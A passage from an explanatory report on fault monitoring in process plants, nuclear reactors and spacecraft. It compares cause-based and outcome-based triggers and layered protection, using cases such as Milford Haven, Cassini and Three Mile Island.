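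If a fault shifts the average residual by *m*, the sum grows by about *m* − *κ* per reading, and the alarm comes after roughly *H*/(*m* − *κ*) readings. For a shift of 0.2 bar, that is 0.5/0.1, or about five readings. Raising *κ* to 0.15 bar doubles the delay, and if the shift is smaller than *κ*, the sum tends to fall back to zero without causing an alarm. Designers commonly set *κ* to half the smallest shift worth catching. Raising *H* lengthens the detection delay in proportion but reduces the false alarm rate much faster. The test as written responds only to positive residuals, so a monitor normally runs a second sum with the sign reversed.

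### Fault signatures

To isolate the fault, the monitor checks which residuals have responded and in which direction. Engineers work out the expected pattern for each fault in advance and call it the fault's signature. In the table, + means the measurement is above the prediction, − means it is below, and 0 means the two agree.

| Fault | Pressure | Vent flow | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve stuck shut | + | − | 0 |
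| Small vapour leak | 0 | − | 0 |
| Temperature sensor drifting low | 0 | 0 | − |
| Vent-flow meter drifting low | 0 | − | 0 |

A stuck valve blocks the flow and lets the pressure build. The liquid gets hotter, but the boiling point that the model predicts from the pressure rises with it, so the temperature residual stays at zero. A leak lowers only the vent flow. When the temperature sensor drifts, the controller heats the liquid too much, but as long as the valve can release the extra vapour, the only mismatch is between the measured temperature and the predicted boiling point.

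The leak and the drifting flow meter produce the same signature. More data from these instruments will not distinguish them, and a longer cumulative sum only strengthens the evidence that one of the two is present. A leak of toxic vapour requires clearing the room, whereas a bad meter can be repaired at the next convenient moment. The designer can either have the monitor treat every such signature as a leak or add an instrument. With a second flow meter in the vent line, a leak makes both meters read low, while drift in one meter makes their readings differ.

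Kitts shows the same limit in a circuit that adds three binary digits and outputs a sum digit and a carry digit. In the example, inputs of 1, 0 and 0 should give a sum of 1 and a carry of 0, but the circuit gives 0 for both. The diagnosis takes each component in turn, allows its output to be anything, and checks whether the observed result becomes possible. Two components pass this check, and the readings aren't enough to tell which has failed. Kitts also warns against clearing every component that feeds an output known to be correct, because one of the two suspects also feeds the correct carry digit and would be wrongly cleared.

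A new test can sometimes show which suspect is faulty. If the third input changes to 1 and the first suspect still gives the wrong signal, the carry digit will now be wrong too, whereas the second suspect cannot affect the carry digit. Such tests are possible with a circuit on a workbench, but changing the inputs to a working plant or a satellite to learn about a fault may itself be risky.

### Diagnosis on board a spacecraft

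Spacecraft are well suited to cause-based monitors because nobody can inspect them and radio signals from distant ones arrive too late for ground staff to intervene. Yet most spacecraft do little diagnosis of their own. *On-Board Model-Based Fault Diagnosis for Autonomous Proximity Operations* (Schulte and Spencer, 2018) reports that engineers usually decide at design time what each symptom means and link it directly to one response. This fails when several faults begin with the same symptom but need different responses.

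Schulte and Spencer instead propose a state machine, a model of a system's possible conditions and the rules for moving between them. It stays in a "no fault" state until a detection check triggers, then works through a list of candidate faults with a specific test for each. If a test confirms its fault within a set time, the machine starts the response for that fault. Otherwise it moves to the next candidate. It returns to "no fault" after the fault has gone and a recovery period has passed.

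They tested the design in a simulated Mars sample-return mission, in which an orbiter approaches a small container that is also in orbit. They simulated four faults that could each make the container disappear from the camera's view. In one run, the orbiter's pointing control failed and the container drifted out of the picture. The machine had the orbiter sweep the sky until the camera found the container again, and the approach continued to a successful capture. A monitor that aborted whenever the container disappeared would have ended the attempt unnecessarily.

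In Schulte and Spencer's design, the orbiter diagnoses a fault before responding only when there is time. Closer to the target, it aborts as soon as it detects a fault and leaves diagnosis until it is safe. When the simulated camera lost power at a range of 4.3 m, the orbiter moved away without first establishing why it could no longer see the container. The same reasoning favours outcome-based monitors when every cause calls for the same response.

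Few of these systems have flown. Schulte and Spencer name the attitude control of Cassini, NASA's probe to Saturn, as one of the few cases of onboard diagnosis during a mission. They also report that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory compared a state machine with a traditional list of rules for a solar probe. The laboratory found that both could express the same protections. It favoured the state machine because people could understand and review it more easily, but chose the rules because they had a long record in flight.

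### Detection rates on a simulated chemical plant

Researchers have tested whether monitors can detect faults early, most often on the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer simulation of a chemical plant published in 1993. The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. The simulation includes 52 measured or controlled quantities and about 20 standard faults that researchers can switch on.

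*Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (Zhang, 2026) compared eight methods on 21 of these faults. All eight learn normal behaviour from fault-free data and trigger when new data depart from it. The simplest is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs normal readings more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the difference between a reading and its reconstruction serves as a residual. The method sums the squared residuals over all sensors and a few recent readings, then compares the total with a limit taken from healthy operation. Zhang's own method adds a map of which quantities influence which others.

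The table gives detection and false alarm rates for a selection of faults. Both are percentages of individual readings, as in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025), not of whole faults.

| Fault | Autoencoder: detected | Autoencoder: false alarms | Zhang's method: detected | Zhang's method: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6: loss of a feed | 100 | 1.9 | 99.9 | 3.2 |
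| 14: reactor cooling valve sticks | 100 | 6.3 | 99.9 | 3.2 |
| 13: slow drift in the reaction | 95.4 | 3.1 | 95.8 | 4.5 |
| 11: reactor cooling water temperature varies | 76.5 | 8.1 | 95.6 | 3.9 |
| 10: temperature of feed C varies | 50.9 | 1.9 | 88.0 | 1.9 |
| 5: step in condenser cooling water temperature | 37.4 | 3.8 | 99.9 | 7.1 |
| 19: cause not disclosed | 23.0 | 3.1 | 67.9 | 6.5 |
| 15: condenser cooling valve sticks | 9.1 | 3.8 | 21.9 | 4.5 |
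| 9: temperature of feed D varies | 7.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 5.1 |
| 3: step in temperature of feed D | 6.5 | 4.4 | 17.9 | 12.9 |
| Average of all 21 faults | 68.6 | 4.8 | 82.2 | 5.9 |

Every method largely misses faults 3, 9 and 15. For fault 9, the autoencoder flags 7.9 per cent of readings during the fault and 6.9 per cent when nothing is wrong, so an alarm is almost no evidence of the fault. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, note that researchers widely regard these three faults as undetectable and routinely leave them out of comparisons, which inflates the published averages.

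A designer cannot assume that a monitor will detect two faults of the same type equally well. Faults 14 and 15 are both sticking cooling-water valves, the first on the reactor and the second on the condenser, but the autoencoder flags all of the readings for fault 14 and only 9 per cent for fault 15.

Some of the missed faults may be harmless, since a fault that hardly changes any reading may have little effect on the plant. This is more plausible for a slightly warm feed than for a sticking valve, which may matter only when the valve has to move. The third argument for cause-based monitors, that they reveal lost protection, is therefore weakest for faults like number 15.

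Fault 5 is better evidence for early detection. In a separate comparison, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, tested plain limits on each sensor against linear models that each predict one sensor's reading from all the others. On fault 5, the plain limits classified 41 per cent of readings correctly and the linear models 99.7 per cent. So during much of the fault, each sensor stayed within its normal range while the relations between sensors were abnormal. These figures are accuracies, which count both detections and correctly ignored normal readings, so they do not show how many false alarms either approach raised.

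These figures warrant caution. Zhang designed the winning method, and each single-fault false alarm rate comes from only about 160 normal readings, so one extra false alarm moves it by more than half a percentage point. The averages are more reliable, but a false alarm rate of 5.9 per cent still means about 28 flagged readings on a day when nothing is wrong, because the simulated plant produces a reading every three minutes, or 480 a day.

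Results also vary with details of the method. Zhang's autoencoder detects fault 4, a step change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, in 99.6 per cent of readings. The graph-network method of Ammar Khodja and colleagues scored 0.515 on the same fault, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One likely reason is that their method subtracts the average from each stretch of data, which removes most traces of a steady shift.

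The most serious doubt is whether the detection rates would hold on a real plant. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) ran 11 detectors on a simulated process and on data from a working sodium test facility, using imitation cyber-attacks instead of ordinary faults. The detectors ranked in roughly the same order on both, but their detection rates did not carry over. Blakely also cites Hartung and colleagues, whose study of thirty methods found scores on two pilot plants far below those usually published for Tennessee Eastman.

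Detecting a fault is also easier than explaining it. The graph network in the study by Ammar Khodja and colleagues learns a weight for every pair of sensors. These weights, which researchers often assume show how a plant is connected, picked out few of the known connections. Of 22 pairs known to be linked by pipes, control loops or physical laws, 2 were among the network's 50 strongest pairs, while a simple correlation between sensors found 7.

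### Anticipatory reactor trips

Nuclear plants have for decades used a simpler cause-based trigger that needs no model or residuals. This trigger, called an anticipatory trip, shuts the reactor down as soon as a particular piece of equipment stops, before the effects reach the reactor. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission description of one reactor protection system lists two anticipatory trips, one for loss of the main feedwater and one for a turbine trip (the turbine's automatic shutdown), alongside ordinary limits on temperature and pressure.

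NRC's *Issue 90*, a review of how plants maintain these trips, explains what happens in a pressurised-water reactor without one. Hot water from the core heats a second body of water in the steam generators, producing the steam that drives the turbine. When the turbine stops, it no longer draws off that steam, so the core's water loses much of its cooling. The water heats up, expands and compresses the steam cushion that controls its pressure. The rising pressure would eventually trigger a reactor shutdown, but a relief valve will probably have opened by then. A loss of feedwater leads to the same sequence because the steam generators run short of the water that carries the heat away.

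The danger is that the relief valve may not close again after it opens, which would drain water from the reactor. *Issue 90* assumes that this happens about once in every 100 openings. It happened in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, at a plant built by Babcock and Wilcox.

*Basis for Raising Arming Threshold for Anticipatory Reactor Trip on Turbine Trip* (Tally and Weimer, 1986) describes how that company's plants had handled a turbine trip until then. The control system reduced the reactor's power and kept it running, and some plants had managed this from full power. This was the mild, targeted response that supporters of cause-based monitors recommend. But according to the NRC's evaluation, printed with the report, it relied to some degree on the relief valve opening. The valve opened at 2,255 pounds per square inch, before pressure reached the 2,355 at which the reactor would shut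 down.

After the accident, the NRC required changes to keep the valve closed. Operators raised its opening pressure to 2,450 and lowered the shutdown pressure to 2,300, so that the reactor would shut down before the valve opened instead of after. They also had to install an anticipatory trip that shut the reactor down whenever the turbine tripped at more than 20 per cent power. The changes were meant to ensure that a stuck-open valve would cause a loss of coolant less than once in 1,000 years of reactor operation.

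Between 1980 and the start of 1985, the new trip shut down Babcock and Wilcox reactors 52 times, or about 1.5 times a year for each of the seven reactors in the company's calculation. Each shutdown required the safety systems to operate. Some shutdowns were avoidable, because twelve began at or below 40 per cent power, where reducing the power would often have been enough.

The company therefore asked to raise the trip's threshold to 45 per cent power. It assumed that 30 per cent of attempts to keep the reactor running would fail and end in a shutdown on high pressure. This would add 0.10 such shutdowns per reactor each year to the existing 1.86. With the new pressure settings, each one had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening the relief valve, so the extra risk was negligible. The NRC accepted the argument in April 1986. Babcock and Wilcox did the analysis for owners who wanted fewer shutdowns,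 but the NRC reviewed the method and the plant records it used.

The episode is mixed evidence for cause-based triggers. The anticipatory trip acted before the pressure rose, as intended, but Tally and Weimer conclude that the valve was very unlikely to open after a turbine trip with or without it. Most of the reduction in that risk came from changing two pressure settings, both outcome-based. The anticipatory trip also replaced a mild response with a harsh one, so the plants gained warning time but had more shutdowns.

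Anticipatory trips also provide a real example of protection lost without any visible sign. NRC inspectors found that operators of some older plants did little or no maintenance on them, because the plants' licence conditions did not mention them. A reactor with a failed turbine trip still runs at normal pressure and temperature, so a limit on either would not reveal the fault. *Issue 90* estimates the consequence for plants from two other manufacturers by assuming that a neglected trip fails 1 time in 100 and a maintained one 1 time in 10,000. On those assumptions, neglect would cause about one additional small loss of coolant per 100,000 years of reactor operation. The estimate is low because other trips and the operators can still shut the reactor down. The NRC's safety analyses do not rely on anticipatory trips.

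### Faults that nobody listed

The main objection to cause-based monitors is that they can diagnose only the faults on their list. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared learning methods, including programs that identify the fault as well as detect it. The best of these was right 99 per cent of the time, but it had trained on labelled examples of all 20 faults. It would label a new fault as one of those 20, and the response for that label might do harm. Schulte and Spencer's state machine has a different weakness. If none of its tests confirms a fault, it goes back to the start of the list and tries again.

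Supporters reply that only diagnosis needs the list. Kitts stresses that detection compares the system with a model of proper behaviour, so nobody needs to have imagined the failure beforehand. The Tennessee Eastman results support this. Zhang's method, trained only on normal data, flagged between 68 and 98 per cent of the readings during faults 16 to 20, whose causes the plant's creators never disclosed.

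A monitor can therefore raise an "unknown fault" alarm when the residuals are large but match no signature. The tank's signature table, for example, has no row for a heater switch that welds closed. If that happens, the pressure residual turns positive, but the vent flow matches its prediction, because the valve is passing as much as it can, and the temperature matches the boiling point. No row in the table has this pattern, so the monitor reports an unknown fault.

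The reply works, but much of the cause-based design's appeal is lost. Without a diagnosis, the monitor can't choose a targeted response and has to use one that is safe for most faults, such as cutting power to the heater. The alarm also fires in the same way for any unlisted fault that disturbs the readings, much like an outcome-based monitor. For the heater, it does little more than a pressure switch set just above 6 bar would.

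The unknown-fault alarm still has one disadvantage compared with an outcome-based monitor. An outcome-based monitor triggers when the system leaves the safe range, while this alarm triggers when the system leaves its normal range, which is usually much narrower. Many departures from normal are harmless or even deliberate. Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that when a plant changes its operating conditions on purpose, methods trained on one fixed definition of normal raise false alarms. If engineers widen the definition to cover every condition the plant has run in, moderate faults fall within it and go undetected.

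## The case for layering both in process plants and spacecraft

Many engineers use both kinds of monitor. A cause-based monitor acts early, while a mild response such as switching to a spare sensor is still enough, so a wrong diagnosis does little harm. An outcome-based monitor acts last, with a drastic response such as shutting the system down. A correct diagnosis keeps the system running and prevents it from reaching the outcome trigger, which still fires if the diagnosis is wrong, late or missing. Launch vehicle designers pair primary and secondary abort triggers for similar reasons, but process plants and spacecraft have the longest record of layering monitors this way.

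### The layers of a process plant

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Designers who follow it divide a plant's protection into layers, each of which should be able to stop an accident if the ones before it fail. The tank from the earlier sections would need an emergency relief valve as well as the valve that normally holds its pressure at 6 bar. Its layers might then look like this.

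| Layer | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop | The temperature differs from its set value | The controller adjusts the heater |
| Operator alarm | The vent flow is missing, or the pressure passes 7 bar | An operator investigates and opens a spare vent |
| Automatic trip | The pressure reaches 10 bar | A separate relay cuts power to the heater |
| Emergency relief valve | The pressure reaches 12 bar | The pressure overcomes a spring, and the valve releases vapour |

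The control loop corrects any deviation, whether or not a fault caused it. Most cause-based triggers belong to the alarm layer, where a person can check the diagnosis before acting. When the normal valve sticks, the flow alarm sounds at minute 1 and the pressure alarm at minute 2. The operator then has six minutes to open the spare vent before the trip cuts the heater at minute 8. If the trip fails too, the emergency valve opens at minute 12, two bar below the tank's burst pressure.

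The automatic trip consists of one or more sensors, a logic unit and a device that acts on the plant, such as a valve or relay. It acts without a diagnosis because cutting the heater works for all three of the tank's faults, and a trip that had to identify the fault first would fail whenever the diagnosis failed. Anticipatory reactor trips are an exception, but they need only one signal from one piece of equipment.

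Designers estimate the benefit of the layers by multiplying the frequency of a fault by the probability that each layer fails to stop it. Suppose a fault raises the tank's pressure once in ten years. If the operator fails to stop it 1 time in 10, the trip 1 time in 100 and the emergency valve 1 time in 100, the tank bursts about once in a million years. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

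IEC 61511 grades trips by their average probability of failing when needed. A trip at the lowest grade fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times, and each higher grade fails a tenth as often. The standard allows designers to credit the ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, partly because engineers build and maintain it less strictly than the trip.

### One sensor, two or three

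A trip's sensor can stick at a normal reading, a dangerous undetected failure that nobody notices until the next test or emergency. It can also read too high and shut the plant down unnecessarily. Adding sensors reduces one or both problems, depending on how many must agree to trigger the trip. Either sensor can trigger it in a one-out-of-two arrangement, while any two must agree in a two-out-of-three arrangement.

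Let *λ* be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per sensor, *T* the time between tests, *s* the rate of false trips per sensor and *R* the time to repair a sensor after a false trip. The figures below are based on assumed values of *λ* = 0.02 per year, *T* = 1 year, *s* = 0.05 per year and *R* = 24 hours (0.0027 years).

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips per year |
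|---|---|---|
| One sensor | *λT*/2 = 0.01 | *s* = 0.05 |
| One out of two | (*λT*)²/3 = 0.00013 | 2*s* = 0.10 |
| Two out of three | (*λT*)² = 0.0004 | 6*s*²*R* = 0.00004 |

The first column follows from how failures accumulate between tests. Just after a test, a sensor is working. A time *t* later, its chance of having failed is about *λt*, which averages *λT*/2 over the year. A one-out-of-two arrangement fails only if both sensors have failed, which has a probability of (*λt*)² and an average of (*λT*)²/3. This is more than the square of the single sensor's average, because both sensors are most likely to have failed late in the year. A two-out-of-three arrangement fails if any two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so its probability of failure is three times that of the one-out-of-two arrangement.

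Two sensors that can each trigger a trip cause twice as many spurious trips as one sensor. If two out of three sensors must agree, a single false reading does not cause a trip. When each sensor reads falsely at a rate of *s* and takes time *R* to repair, single false readings occur at a rate of 3*s*. A spurious trip follows only if one of the other two sensors also reads falsely during the repair, which has a probability of 2*sR*, so spurious trips occur at a rate of 6*s*²*R*.

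The one-out-of-two arrangement is 75 times less likely than a single sensor to miss an emergency, but it shuts the plant down needlessly once in 10 years instead of once in 20. The two-out-of-three arrangement is 25 times less likely than a single sensor to miss one, and it shuts the plant down needlessly only about once in 24,000 years. With three sensors, operators can also see which reading disagrees with the other two, much as airliners compare their sensors. These advantages make two out of three attractive where a needless shutdown is expensive.

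The figure of 24,000 years is not credible because it depends on sensors never failing together. Three gauges on one connecting pipe all go wrong if the pipe clogs, and a technician with a faulty calibration instrument can misadjust all three. Engineers commonly allow for this by assuming that a fixed share of failures, *β*, disables every sensor at once. These shared failures behave like those of a single sensor, so they add *βλT*/2 to the probability of failure on demand. For two-out-of-three voting, they also add *βs* to the rate of spurious trips. With *β* at 10 per cent, the results change as follows.

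| Arrangement | Failure on demand, no shared causes | Failure on demand, 10% shared | Spurious trips per year, no shared causes | Spurious trips per year, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.00004 | 0.005 |

The shared causes contribute 0.001 to the failure probability of each arrangement, more than everything else combined. Two sensors are now only 9 times less likely to fail than one, rather than 75 times, and adding a fourth or fifth sensor could not bring the failure probability below 0.001. Spurious trips in the two-out-of-three arrangement become about 120 times more frequent, but still happen only once in 200 years. To lower the failure probability further, the designer has to reduce *β*, for example by using different types of gauge on separate pipes,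 or test the sensors more often.

The trip also depends on a single relay that cuts the heater. If the relay fails as often as one sensor, it adds 0.01 to the probability of failure, several times more than the three sensors together.

### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

The operator alarm is usually the weakest layer because it depends on a person having time to think. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires wrecked part of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and injured 26 people, none of them seriously. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997 as *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

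A thunderstorm that morning had disturbed several units, and operators spent the following hours trying to keep one of them running. An outlet valve on one of its columns was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave. Relief valves opened and sent hydrocarbons towards the flare, a stack that burns off unwanted gas. The drum meant to catch any liquid overfilled, liquid entered a pipe designed for gas, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

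In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nearly nine in ten were labelled high priority, so the labels did not help the operators choose between them. A later guideline from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, suggests that operators can manage about ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset, which is about 1/25 of the rate at Milford Haven.

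Device-level alarms produce floods because one disturbance affects many devices. Even on the tank, a stuck valve could set off separate alarms for missing flow, high pressure and high temperature. All three would be correct, but the operator couldn't tell from them which reading to look at first. A refinery has thousands of such alarms, and an upset that spreads from one unit to the next can set off hundreds of them just when the operator most needs a diagnosis.

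HSE recommended fewer alarms, with the safety-critical ones clearly distinguishable from the rest. It also wanted displays that gave an overview of the process, including a balance of the material entering and leaving. This balance would have shown liquid building up in the column even if no one suspected the valve. HSE also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm from the control system.

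The last recommendation supports layering, but it also lowers the value of the alarm layer. The earlier calculation for the tank assumed that the operator stops nine out of ten pressure rises. In a flood of alarms the operator might stop none, and the tank would burst once in 100,000 years instead of once in a million. Designers can still count on the operator to handle an isolated fault when few other alarms are sounding.

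### Component checks and safe mode in spacecraft

On a distant spacecraft, onboard computers have to do the operator's work. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and flies many of NASA's planetary probes, divides this work between two levels. According to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, a subsystem such as the radio or the power supply handles a fault itself if it can recover without affecting other subsystems. The main computer usually handles faults that affect the whole craft.

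At the subsystem level, the typical response is to swap a failed unit for a spare. Hogan (2009), in *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*, gives the example of a unit that measures the craft's rotation. If its output drops to zero, the monitor treats the unit as failed and switches to the backup, without needing to identify the cause. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of the laboratory's design practice, requires monitors to trace a failure only as far as the craft can isolate or correct it. This keeps the diagnosis simple, because a spare unit is the right remedy whether the old one has a broken wire or a bad chip.

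System-level monitors watch conditions that would threaten the craft whatever had produced them. A common one is low voltage on the power bus, the line that supplies the craft's equipment. A short circuit can cause it, but so can an operator who switches on too many instruments at once. If the voltage falls too far, the main computer loses power and can no longer run any protective program. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, describes how the Saturn probe Cassini would respond to a short circuit in one of its three generators:

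1. The power system detects the drop and waits for a set time, in case it is only momentary.
2. It isolates all three generators from each other, switches off all non-essential equipment and restores the voltage. It then switches the essential equipment back on.
3. When the main computer is working again, it checks each generator and reconnects the healthy ones.
4. The computer puts the craft into safe mode.

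The diagnosis comes in the third step, after the power system has dealt with the immediate danger. Safe mode then gives engineers on Earth time for a fuller diagnosis. In safe mode, the craft cancels its stored commands, keeps non-essential equipment off, holds a position that keeps its temperature safe and listens for instructions. JPL's practice requires that the craft can survive in this mode for at least two weeks.

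*Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar division on Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere and is often out of contact with Earth. When the spacecraft's computers can trace a fault to one subsystem, they deal with it there and the spacecraft keeps working. If any of nine critical conditions occurs, the spacecraft enters one of three safe modes without diagnosing the cause. These conditions include low battery charge, excessive temperature and sunlight on parts that the heat shield should cover.

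Cassini's record suggests that a layer that acts without diagnosing the cause is useful. Morgan lists six entries into safe mode between launch in 1997 and late 2010. Two followed mistakes in commands that operators had stored on board, and two followed cosmic-ray hits. Another began when the craft switched on a spare star tracker that was out of line with its twin, and the last came from an attitude-control setting that was too sensitive. None involved a worn-out part of the kind that a spare replaces. To keep the design simple, JPL's practice did not require automatic protection against operator errors, but safe mode covered them anyway. The entry caused by the over-sensitive setting looks like a false alarm, however, and nobody can be sure how many of the other five problems would have harmed the craft.

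Safe mode also has drawbacks, so spacecraft need milder responses too. Once Cassini was orbiting Saturn, it needed three course corrections on each orbit, and a two-week recovery could have taken it off its planned route. Engineers added a step that began an hour after safe mode and raised the craft's data rate from 5 to 1,896 bits per second to help them find the fault sooner. Cosmic rays also sometimes tripped one of Cassini's 192 electronic power switches, which had happened 33 times by the time Morgan wrote. Engineers wrote a cause-based monitor that checked the switches in turn and applied a response suited to each. If the switch for a particular instrument tripped, for example, the monitor turned on a heater to keep the instrument warm.

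The drastic response is itself dangerous during some events. A probe that enters safe mode while braking into orbit may fly past the planet and have no second chance to enter orbit. During such an event, JPL therefore puts completing it ahead of the craft's safety. The system-level monitor still does not need to identify the fault, but it needs data on what the craft is doing.

Mars Observer illustrates the risk of relying on component checks alone. NASA lost contact with the probe in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. In a draft handbook on fault management, NASA (2012) repeats the lesson that most of the probe's protection managed spare units at a low level, without a design for the craft as a whole. It also repeats the recommendation that a craft detect large errors in its orientation and correct them with its thrusters. This check would respond to a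 tumbling craft whether the cause was a leak, a stuck thruster or a software error. Investigators never established with certainty why contact was lost, so it is not known whether such a check would have saved Mars Observer.

### Rasmussen's argument for monitoring objectives

In most of these designs, engineers divide the work by severity, with component faults at the bottom and threats to the craft at the top. Robert Rasmussen, an engineer at JPL, proposed a different basis in *GN&C Fault Protection Fundamentals*, a paper on guidance, navigation and control that JPL's *Publications* lists under a February 2008 conference. He argued that fault protection should monitor whether the system is meeting its objectives. In his view, its purpose is to preserve the system's functions, and responding to faults is only a means to that end.

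noodley (2011), in *GN&C Fault Protection Fundamentals Notes*, a reader's summary with quotations, gives the main steps. A system fails when it violates its objectives. Most fault monitors contain no information about those objectives, only rules that designers wrote in advance, and such rules rest on assumptions about the conditions in which they will apply. On the tank, a rule that opens the spare vent whenever the flow stops suits a stuck valve. But the flow also stops when the heater is off, and opening the vent then would lower the pressure further. A controller with the explicit objective of holding 6 bar would not open it.

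Rasmussen distinguishes two kinds of error. A control error means that the system cannot meet its objective, and it calls for a response. An example is the tank's pressure rising whatever the controller does. An expectation error means that the measurements do not fit the controller's model, as when the vent flow is lower than predicted. It calls for a better estimate of the system's state, which may include diagnosing a fault. This is close to the distinction between outcome-based and cause-based triggers, but Rasmussen uses diagnosis to update the controller's information, and any drastic action depends on the threat to the objective.

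Under his scheme, the controller responsible for an objective should deal with any failure to meet it as locally as possible. If it cannot, it should report the failure to a higher level, which can then change the objectives. Safe mode works this way, giving up the scientific programme to preserve the spacecraft.

The argument depends on the designer listing every objective, which is as hard as drawing a correct safe envelope. If one of two relief valves sticks, the fault violates an objective only if the designer listed keeping a spare valve available. Rasmussen accepts that any diagnosis may be mistaken, and describes the art of fault protection as being "wrong as painlessly as possible". For ambiguous cases he suggests falling back to a simpler configuration or taking an action that reveals more about the fault. Cassini does some of both after a long silence from Earth. It enters safe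 mode, then tries one combination of radio equipment after another, with pauses of several hours for engineers to make contact.

Rasmussen argues from principle and gives no failure rates to show that monitoring objectives works better. JPL's older practice already included part of this approach, since a response was to begin only if the spacecraft's performance was unacceptable or the mission or a subsystem was at significant risk.

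### Shared sensors and interacting layers

Critics of layering object that the layers are less independent than designers assume when they multiply the layers' failure probabilities. A shared sensor is the clearest example. Suppose the tank's operator relies on a pressure alarm that reads the same gauge as the automatic trip, and that a faulty gauge causes all the trip's failures. The alarm then fails whenever the trip does, so both fail together once in 100 demands instead of once in 1,000, and the alarm adds no protection. IEC 61511 restricts a related kind of sharing, in which the controller and the trip use the same device. If that device's failure could both create the hazard and disable the trip, the designer may share it only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

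Spare units can share weaknesses even when they are not wired together. Hogan notes that a design error affects every unit of the same type, and that a solar flare can blind both the main attitude sensor and its identical spare. One remedy is a different kind of instrument, such as a magnetometer that gives a rougher measure of the craft's orientation. The mechanism that switches to the spare can also fail, and JPL reports numerous cases in which a supposedly redundant system did not transfer to its backup. The standard analysis of failure modes considers one item at a time, as Jones and colleagues note, so engineers can overlook these dependencies. The Parker Solar Probe team also worked backwards from each dangerous effect to its possible causes.

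Layers can also interfere with each other even when they all work. At Milford Haven, the relief valves protected the column by sending hydrocarbons towards the flare, where the liquid overfilled the drum. In spacecraft, Morgan explains, designers assume that only one fault occurs at a time and treat anything a monitor detects during a response as a symptom of that fault. This prevents competing responses, but it could delay the response to a real second fault. Designers also make some monitors wait so that others can act first. If the tank's switch at 10 bar waited two minutes in case the flow monitor solved the problem, it would act at minute 10 instead of minute 8. Because of the stored heat, the heater must be cut by minute 14, so the warning time would fall from six minutes to four.

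Early layers also change which faults reach the last one. If the flow monitor handles most stuck valves, a larger share of the remaining demands on the pressure trip will come from faults the flow monitor couldn't handle, such as a power failure or badly calibrated instruments. These faults are also the most likely to affect the trip. Tests on ordinary faults may therefore overstate how often the trip will work when the earlier layers have failed.

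More layers also mean more software to write and test. *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Cancro and Trela, 2009) describes tests on a pair of NASA spacecraft that observe the Sun. Engineers repeated ten core tests on both craft, including tests of a last layer meant to work if all other responses failed. Another 21 had to succeed only once, on either craft. In one of these, a simulated clock fault left the craft unresponsive because of a software error. The craft passed after engineers corrected the error, so they did not repeat the test. A later version of the software exposed the flaw again, and they discovered it only because a different team was using the tests to check a simulator. *NASA Spacecraft Fault Management Workshop Results* cites a study of five missions, four of which had significant overruns because their planners had underestimated the complexity of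 fault management.

Supporters of layering reply that these problems call for layers that differ more from each other. The tank's emergency relief valve is a good example. It relies on a spring and needs no gauge, electricity or software, so a fault that disables the trip's electronics does not affect it. But the same engineers may have sized the valve and set the trip using one estimate of how fast the heater can produce vapour. If that estimate is too low, the trip may cut the heater too late and the valve may be too small to release the vapour.

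## Whether monitors that ignore causes cope better with unforeseen failures

Supporters claim that outcome-based monitors cover faults nobody listed in advance. The nuclear industry has applied this idea on a large scale. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could protect the reactor before they knew what had gone wrong. An emergency procedure works like a runtime monitor operated partly by people. Operators read the instruments, and when a stated condition is met, they respond by following the written steps.

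### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The President's Commission on the Accident at TMI reconstructed what followed. Pressure in the reactor's cooling loop rose until a relief valve opened, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, both as designed. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve's opening mechanism no longer had power, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

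They also misjudged how much water the reactor held because they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank on the cooling loop that holds water with a cushion of steam above it. A high level normally means the reactor has plenty of water. But as the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed liquid from the reactor into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water.

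Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling loop. This trigger was outcome-based, so a broken pipe would also have set it off. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The Commission concluded that if the crew had left the pumps running, the accident would have been little more than a minor inconvenience.

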